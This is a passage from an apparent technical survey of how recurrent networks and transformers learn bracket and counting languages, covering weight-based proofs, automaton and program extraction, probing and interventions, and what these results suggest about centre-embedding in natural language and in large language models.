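| Addition language | probabilities correct to within 0.2, and to within 10⁻⁴ where the next symbol is certain |
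| Dyck-1 | a closing bracket or end symbol gets probability 0 wherever it is illegal |
| Binary addition | every digit of the sum is correct |

The Dyck-1 theorem is weaker than the others because the network's probabilities are wrong. The probability of a new bracket should always be 0.3, but the network gives it 1/3 when up to three brackets are open, 1/5 when four to six are open, and progressively less at greater depths.

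The binary addition network reads one digit of each number per step, starting from the right. It adds the two digits and the carry, halves the total and rounds down to get the next carry, then subtracts twice that carry from the total to get the digit of the sum. If the carry is right at one step, it is right at the next, which proves that the network adds numbers of any length correctly. The training data contained only numbers up to 20.

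There are no proofs for a^n b^n c^n d^n or Dyck-2, because the search found only imperfect networks for them.

All the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a counter on a real computer eventually reaches a limit. They also rely on units that gradient descent has trouble training. The search could choose between linear, ReLU, sigmoid, square, rounding-down and step functions. A step function gives the same output for a count of 1 as for a count of 1,000, which is why the table needs so few rows. But its slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent can't use it to work out how to adjust the weights. The trained LSTMs with leaking counters have no such proof, since their count after k a's is not exactly k.

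### Extracting an automaton

Most trained networks are too complicated to analyse this way. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, build a finite automaton that imitates the network and is easier to inspect. They use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, which relies on two types of query:

- A membership query asks whether a string is valid. Running the network on the string gives the answer.
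- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string. If it does not, the answer must include a counterexample.

Suppose the network recognises Dyck-1. Membership queries show that the empty string and `()` are valid, while `(`, `)` and `((` are not. These answers don't yet distinguish `(` from `)`, so L* proposes a two-state automaton in which both lead to the same state. This automaton accepts `))`, which the network rejects. The counterexample shows that appending `)` to `(` gives a valid string but appending it to `)` does not, so L* gives them separate states. The new automaton handles one level of nesting but wrongly rejects `(())`, which is the next counterexample.

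Equivalence queries are the hard part, and Weiss and colleagues can only approximate the answer. They divide the network's possible internal states into regions and treat each region as one state of a second automaton. They explore the two automata side by side, and when the automata conflict, they run the strings involved through the network. This shows either that the L* automaton is wrong, which gives them a counterexample, or that the regions are too coarse, in which case they split one and start again. Every counterexample is therefore a string that the L* automaton and the network classify differently, but the network may still differ from both automata when those agree.

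Weiss and colleagues tried this on a GRU and an LSTM trained on balanced brackets with letters scattered among them. Both networks classified all of the roughly 44,700 training strings correctly. The first two counterexamples were `))` and `(())`, as in the example above, and later ones raised the automaton's nesting depth one level at a time. The automata reached a depth of eight within 400 seconds. With counterexamples found by random sampling instead, they reached only two levels for the GRU and three for the LSTM.

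The second-to-last counterexample for the GRU was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, so the GRU had not learned Dyck-1. Extracting a finite automaton could never confirm that a network had learned Dyck-1, because a finite automaton can match the language only up to some depth.

On seven standard test languages that need at most five states, extraction found the correct automaton in under two seconds per language. Extraction fails when a network's behaviour is complicated. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, yet accepted the invalid string `25.net`. After about three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the network's own training strings, and the next refinement ran out of time. Such a timeout is still informative, because L* adds a state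 only when real inputs require one.

The method also works on transformers. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the activations just before the output as the network's state. They trained one-layer transformers to name the state of the correct automaton after each symbol. For Dyck-1 limited to one or two levels, extraction recovered the exact automaton in all three runs. When they trained only on valid strings, all three runs at two levels timed out, and the machine extracted for one level had no state for strings that had already broken the rule, because the training data contained none. The missing state matters if the network has to classify a whole string from its final output, but not if a string counts as rejected at its first illegal symbol.

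### Extracting a program

An automaton needs a separate state for every count, whereas a program can describe counting directly. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate a trained transformer into a program and then delete the parts that hardly affect its predictions. For Dyck-1 with at most four levels, four lines remained. One line averages over all positions so far, which gives the fractions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. The next decides what is legal:

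- A bracket may open if the opening fraction minus the closing fraction is less than four times the start-marker fraction.
- A bracket may close if the opening fraction is larger than the closing fraction.
- The string may end if the two fractions are equal.

Each string has exactly one start marker, so the marker's fraction is 1 divided by the number of symbols read. Comparing the other fractions with this one recovers the counts.

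These rules are easy to prove correct at every length, but the proof applies to the program and not to the transformer. Huang and colleagues accept a program if it makes the same predictions as the network throughout at least 90% of sampled strings of up to 150 symbols. By that standard, they found programs for nine of the 14 formal languages on which their transformers generalised to longer strings, and for none of the three on which the transformers did not. This is good evidence that many of the successful networks count roughly as C-RASP predicts, but it does not rule out errors in the remaining strings or beyond length 150.

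### Do equivalent prefixes get the same treatment?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) test a network's internal state using only its outputs. They rely on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, under which two prefixes lead to the same state of the smallest automaton exactly when the same continuations are valid after both.

The Dyck-1 prefixes `(()` and `()(` both leave one bracket open, so the same continuations are valid after each. A network that allows the string to end after `(())` but not after `()()` has treated equivalent prefixes differently. Vafa and colleagues call this a compression error.

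The prefixes `(` and `((` are not equivalent, but the same symbols may legally come next after both. The difference appears only after a closing bracket is added, when `()` may end and `(()` may not. To distinguish ten open brackets from eleven, a test has to add ten closing brackets and then check whether the network predicts that the string may end. A network that fails to distinguish such prefixes makes a distinction error.

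Their experiments use other sequences that a finite automaton can describe. In one, transformers learned to predict turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes in Manhattan. The correct state is the current intersection together with the destination.

| Training routes | Top prediction is legal | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with noise | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
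| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first score is lenient because the network only has to produce one legal turn, and the figures of 1.00 are rounded. Vafa and colleagues prove that if every set of legal next symbols were exactly right, the other two scores would also be perfect. The compression score is stricter, because a single mismatch among 30 sampled continuations makes a pair of prefixes fail. It therefore measures how often the network is fully consistent, not how large its errors are.

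Comparing full continuations instead of only the next turn lowered the random-walk network's compression score from 100% to 50%.

The errors also affect what the networks can do. The network trained on shortest paths produced valid routes 99% of the time. This fell to 6% when each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by the legal turn that the network ranked lowest.

Training data can matter more than the architecture. Two transformers trained on the board game Othello differed little in tests of legal next moves, but the one trained on synthetic games had a compression score of 0.98, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

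### What a network contains and what it uses

Researchers can also look for a quantity such as nesting depth in the network's activations, often with a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict the quantity from the activations. But a network may contain information that it does not use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval therefore also remove the information and check whether the network's predictions change (*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, 2026).

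Small transformers, with two layers and one attention head each, were trained on 10,000 strings from a Dyck language with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. Four more were trained on harder versions with up to 40 types and 18 levels. The main measure was accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after the opening brackets they match, which was 98% or higher.

They looked for nesting depth, the distance between symbols in the nesting structure, and the bracket at the top of the stack. For depth and distance, the table gives the correlation between a probe's predictions and the true values. Identifying the top of the stack doesn't require a probe, because the second layer's attention shows it directly. At a closing bracket, at least 98% of that attention went to the matching opening bracket.

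| Information | Ordinary strings | Longer strings | Deeper strings | Accuracy change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.38 | none |
| Distance | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.19 | none |
| Top of stack | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 | −97 points |

Sharma and colleagues removed depth or distance by deleting the directions in the activations that the probe relied on. They removed the top of the stack by blocking attention to the one matching bracket. Blocking attention to a random position instead lowered the score by only 1.4 points. They also changed the type of an opening bracket so that the network made a mistake, then restored the original activation at a single point. Restoring it just after the second layer's attention always corrected the mistake, while restoring it just before did not.

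The results on longer and deeper strings are more about the probes than the network. The probes were trained on strings of up to 64 symbols, and the longer test strings had at least 128. But the network was trained on strings of up to 512, so its accuracy of at least 99.4% on these strings is not evidence of length generalisation. The weaker correlations show that a probe fitted to short strings can fail on long ones even when the network does not.

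The evidence that the network does not use depth is also weaker than it appears in the table. Choosing the type of a closing bracket does not require knowing the depth, so the main measure would not detect a network that uses depth to decide whether the string may end or another bracket may open. The probes also read the last layer's output, after the network has already found the matching bracket. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the vectors that determine attention, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. For distance, removal had no effect only when they removed very few directions. Removing 16 of the 64 caused an average drop of 32 points.

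Another network with the same design did the matching in its first layer. An intervention therefore shows how one trained network works, and another training run may produce a different mechanism.

### Costs, and the problem of size

| Method | What a positive result establishes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Proof from the weights | correctness at every length, in exact arithmetic | a network small enough to trace |
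| Automaton extraction | specific errors, and a minimum number of states | seconds to minutes, and it may not finish |
| Program extraction | a readable rule that matches most sampled strings | extensive automatic pruning |
| Comparing prefixes | inconsistencies that next-symbol scores miss | a known automaton and many runs |
| Interventions | which parts of the network a prediction depends on | access to activations, and a hypothesis to test |

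Only a proof covers all lengths, and proofs become much harder as networks grow. Huang and colleagues derived a program from a four-layer transformer for the simple task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string. The program had 16 million lines before pruning and three afterwards.

Small unexplained errors are another obstacle. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) derives guaranteed minimum accuracies for one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. A better understanding of the network made the proofs shorter. But errors with no clear structure compound through the calculation, which the paper identifies as a key difficulty. A worst-case proof has to allow for all of them shifting the answer in the wrong direction at once.

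Researchers studying large language models often interpret a simpler stand-in network, trained to have features that are easier to label, instead of the original. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used formal verification to prove an upper limit on how far such a stand-in can differ from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their verifier does not yet scale to the whole model, so they checked each layer separately, and the gap was larger in later layers. Retraining one stand-in lowered the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 when synonyms replaced words in the input.

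A proof can still cover one component of a larger system if the component is designed for it. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) attached a small trainable layer to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The language model reads statements about family relations, such as who is whose mother, and the layer combines them to decide whether one person is another's ancestor. The layer passes only yes-or-no bits from one round to the next, so a finite table describes everything it can do. Two finite checks on the weights decide whether it is correct for any number of statements. Mohsenvand proved this for all 23 layers that had learned the task, and a proof checker verified nine of the proofs. The proofs assume that the family relations contain no cycles and take the language model's reading of each statement as given, so a misread sentence can lead to a wrong answer.

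## Do results on these languages say anything about natural language?

English clauses can nest like brackets, which linguists call centre-embedding. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", the clause "that the dog chased" sits inside the clause about the cat. Another level gives "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed", where three nouns come before three verbs, as in a^3 b^3. The last noun goes with the first verb, just as the last bracket to open is the first to close. Cotterell and colleagues note that a finite automaton cannot handle such sentences if the nesting has no limit.

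People also apply rules to cases that their experience does not settle. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) discusses how English-speaking children turn "The boy who is singing can dance" into a question. Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front would give "Is the boy who singing can dance?" Children do not seem to consider this rule seriously, although linguists have argued that the sentences children hear do little to rule it out. Children move the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires knowing where the inner clause ends.

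Abudy and colleagues argue that if a network cannot learn a simple grammar that it can express, it may approximate natural language extremely well but probably won't capture its full structure.

### From simple rules to harder ones

Whether these results apply to natural language depends on why the networks fail. Abudy and colleagues blame the training objective, and they expect the same problem in larger tasks because language models are trained on a similar one. But their evidence comes from small networks, and even their Toy English has only one noun and three verbs.

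A rule's simplicity is also a poor guide to how easily a network learns it. Computing parity takes one bit of memory. Altabaa and colleagues could not train transformers to do it even for eight-bit strings, although language models built on the same architecture write fluent English.

But fluent English does not refute the argument, because Abudy and colleagues accept that an approximation can be very good. A better test needs sentences where a reader can't guess the answer from meaning. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, wrote 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses, and 9,720 questions about them. In half of the sentences, they swapped the nouns' typical verbs, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". The horse is the one that trumpeted, but a reader guessing from meaning would choose the elephant.

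Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested without a reasoning mode, fell from about 80% accuracy on sentences with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% on sentences with six. With one or two nested clauses, the models did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences. With three or more, they did better on the plausible ones, and with six the gap was over nine percentage points.

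We would expect this if the models had learned an approximation that works on familiar sentences. But a system that had learned the rule and ran short of memory could also do worse as nesting deepened, and rely on meaning when it could no longer track the structure.

### How deeply real sentences nest

Six levels is far deeper than anything in ordinary text. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 real examples of multiple centre-embedding from seven European languages. The deepest had three levels, and multiple centre-embedding was practically absent from speech. None of the examples had the structure of "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", where both inner clauses relativise an object. Every sentence with two or more nested clauses in the test by Madhusudan and colleagues has this structure.

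Repeated embedding is easier at the end of a sentence, as in "I know the man who owns the dog that chased the cat". Even there, according to *Multiple final embedding of clauses*, each further level is about seven times rarer than the one before, up to the fourth or fifth level. In the a^n b^n grammar used earlier, each further level is only 1.4 times rarer. Final embedding also doesn't need a stack, because each clause is complete, apart from its last noun phrase, before the next begins.

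Karlsson concludes that unlimited centre-embedding is not a central feature of language in use. His data show that a network could handle almost all real sentences with a memory for only three or four open clauses. We can't tell from the data whether grammar forbids deeper nesting, because a construction can be grammatical but too rare to appear in a corpus.

### How little memory shallow nesting needs

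Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, calculated how many hidden units an RNN needs to generate Dyck-(k,m), the language of correctly nested brackets with k types and at most m open at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 bracket types and at most three open at once, there are about 10¹⁵ possible sequences of open brackets. A general method that gives each state of an automaton its own hidden units would need about 10²⁰ units, whereas the LSTM that Hewitt and colleagues constructed needs 150.

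Their LSTM divides its memory cell into m slots that act as a stack. An opening bracket goes into the first free slot, and a closing bracket empties the last full one. The output gate exposes only the top of the stack, which determines the legal closing bracket.

Each slot stores the bracket type as a binary code, which takes 17 digits for 100,000 types. The network recognises a code by counting matching 1s, but different codes can get the same count. For example, 01 has one 1 in common with itself and one with 11. Hewitt and colleagues therefore also store each digit flipped, so 01 becomes 0110 and 11 becomes 1100. Now 0110 has two 1s in common with itself and only one with 1100. With a few extra constants, the total is 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m units.

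No design could do much better, because any network has to distinguish all k^m ways of filling the stack. That takes at least m log₂ k bits, or about 50 in this example.

Hewitt and colleagues then trained LSTMs of the size given by their formula, from 6 to 100 hidden units, on languages with 2, 8, 32 or 128 bracket types and a nesting limit of three or five levels. The training strings had up to 84 symbols for three levels and 180 for five, and the test strings were up to twice as long. After training on 20 million symbols, the LSTMs had an error below 0.01% in every language.

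These LSTMs had not simply memorised the possible stacks. With 128 bracket types and five levels of nesting, more than 34 billion stacks are possible, and the training data contained about 0.03% of them. Only 31% of the stacks in the test strings had appeared in training.

The score measures only whether the network chooses the right type of closing bracket. The network passes if it gives the correct type more than 80% of the probability that it assigns to closing brackets. The score does not measure whether the network can predict when a string may end or when another bracket may open. The test strings were also no more deeply nested than the training strings.

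Some networks struggle with longer strings even when the depth is limited. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on Dyck strings with at most four levels of nesting, and the models failed to generalise from 32 bracket pairs to 256. Long sentences with shallow nesting are common in real text, so such failures may matter more for natural language than failures at a depth of 50.

### Artificial languages with realistic word orders

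El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025), in *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, consider languages such as a^n b^n and Dyck far removed from natural language because of their tiny vocabularies and few types of construction, as well as their depth of nesting.

Their own languages have nouns, adjectives, several kinds of verb, prepositions and relative clauses. The grammar gives each word a category that specifies what it combines with and on which side. An English transitive verb, for example, takes an object on its right and then a subject on its left to form a sentence. Reversing these directions changes the word order. The six possible orders of subject, object and verb, combined with four further two-way choices, give 96 languages. Most of the words are English, but `ga` marks the subject and `o` the object. "Kim ga kissed Sandy o" in one language becomes "Kim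 ga Sandy o kissed" in another.

El-Naggar and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers on 80,000 sentences of three to eight words and tested them on sentences of up to 20 words. They measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy in bits. A perplexity of 40 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 40 equally likely words. In the table, S, O and V stand for subject, object and verb.

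| Word order | Share of world's languages | LSTM, 3–8 words | LSTM, 11–20 words | Simple recurrent network, 11–20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOV | 54% | 38.7 | 131.9 | 91.8 |
| SVO | 23% | 38.7 | 160.7 | 93.2 |
| VSO | 12% | 39.1 | 180.9 | 109.0 |
| VOS | 5% | 38.5 | 207.5 | 114.2 |
| OSV | 4% | 38.8 | 141.5 | 94.6 |
| OVS | 1% | 38.4 | 205.5 | 118.0 |

Word order hardly matters at the training lengths, but it makes a large difference on longer sentences. Across all 96 languages, the recurrent networks tended to have lower perplexity on long sentences when the word order was common among real languages (correlations of −0.43 for simple recurrent networks and −0.33 for LSTMs). For transformers, the relationship was clearer at the training lengths than on longer sentences. El-Naggar and colleagues suggest that limited memory favours common word orders, since simple recurrent networks have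 the most limited memory of the three.

The rare order OSV does not fit this pattern, because it was almost as easy as SOV for both recurrent networks. The averages in the table divide more clearly by whether the subject comes before the verb.

High perplexity on long sentences doesn't prove that a network hasn't learned the grammar. No training sentence had more than eight words, so a network could do badly on longer ones just because it had learned to predict the end of a sentence by that point.

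Testing with pairs of sentences of equal length avoids this problem. The network passes if it gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence than to a copy with one error. On sentences of nine or ten words, all three kinds of network scored about 97% when the error was a wrong case marker, but between 77% and 85% when an intransitive verb replaced a transitive one.

El-Naggar and colleagues also tested sentences with one relative clause inside another. Perplexity on these did not correlate significantly with how common a word order is, and they suggest the networks may not have learned the structure. Their languages come closer to real ones in vocabulary and word order, but nested clauses remain a problem.

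### Why people fail on deep nesting

People find nested clauses hard too. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) showed English speakers sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", one word every half second. They asked a question about the innermost clause, such as "Who did the student like?", and gave them five seconds to answer. The participants answered 32.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 98% for GPT-5. They could not reread the sentence, whereas a transformer can attend to every word of it while answering.

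Linguists usually explain such errors by distinguishing competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they manage to do with it. On this view, people know the rule for nesting but run out of working memory. Ziv and colleagues give two reasons to prefer this explanation to a grammar that forbids deep nesting. The difficulty grows with each level instead of starting at a fixed limit, and it eases if the innermost noun is a pronoun, as in "The mouse that the cat that I chased bit died". By contrast, a sentence that breaks a rule of grammar, such as "John ate apple the", is simply wrong.

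*Infinite Languages, Finite Minds* (Christiansen, 1994) argues against the distinction between linguistic competence and performance, and proposes recurrent networks as models of how people process language. If Christiansen is right, a network that fails at the same nesting depths as people may be a good model of them.

*Finitary Models of Language Users* (Miller and Chomsky, 1963) describes how to tell the two cases apart, using two hypothetical devices. One stores the rules of arithmetic but has little working space. The other is designed to do only the sums that the first can manage, so they give identical answers. If both get more memory, the first can do harder sums without further instruction, while the second needs a new design. A person who can multiply two long numbers on paper but not mentally is like the first device.

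### When can a network claim the same excuse?

The a^n b^n networks described earlier include both cases. Memory limits the golden LSTM, which fails much sooner with a 16-bit counter than with a 32-bit one, although its weights are the same. The best trained LSTM fails because its weights make its counter leak, and more precision would not stop the leak.

For language models, the closest equivalent to pencil and paper is space to write out intermediate steps. Ziv and colleagues see no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current models handle centre-embedding, but the results of Madhusudan and colleagues suggest otherwise. The table shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on implausible sentences with and without its extended thinking mode.

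| Questions | One nested clause, no thinking | One nested clause, thinking | Six nested clauses, no thinking | Six nested clauses, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (who did what) | 95.4% | 99.2% | 43.0% | 91.9% |
| Medium (counting entities, linking clauses) | 95.0% | 82.5% | 57.4% | 71.0% |
| Hard (causes and consequences) | 51.2% | 58.3% | 15.6% | 60.8% |

On the easy questions, thinking removed most of the loss from deeper nesting. Miller and Chomsky describe this kind of improvement, which is hard to explain if the model had no usable knowledge of the rule. The corresponding gain for DeepSeek is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek-R1 had both more training and more working space than DeepSeek-V3.

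Letting models reason before answering did not always help. Claude got worse on the medium questions about sentences with one nested clause, and it sometimes reached the right count of entities in its written reasoning but then dropped it. Amouyal and colleagues found that thinking raised accuracy on doubly nested sentences by 35 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model but lowered it by 27 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter one. GPT-5 still failed on long Dyck strings with reasoning switched on, though the demanding answer format may have contributed.

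Success with extra space also doesn't show where the model's knowledge came from. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses an argument by the philosopher Dupre that a model trained to imitate what people say may reveal little about their competence. Ordinary text contains almost no deep nesting, but it includes explanations of grammar, which a model could apply step by step.

Artificial languages allow a cleaner test. A researcher can train a network with an external stack on shallow strings, freeze its weights, enlarge the stack and test it on deeper strings. If the network now succeeds on strings where it used to run out of room, its earlier failures were due to limited memory.
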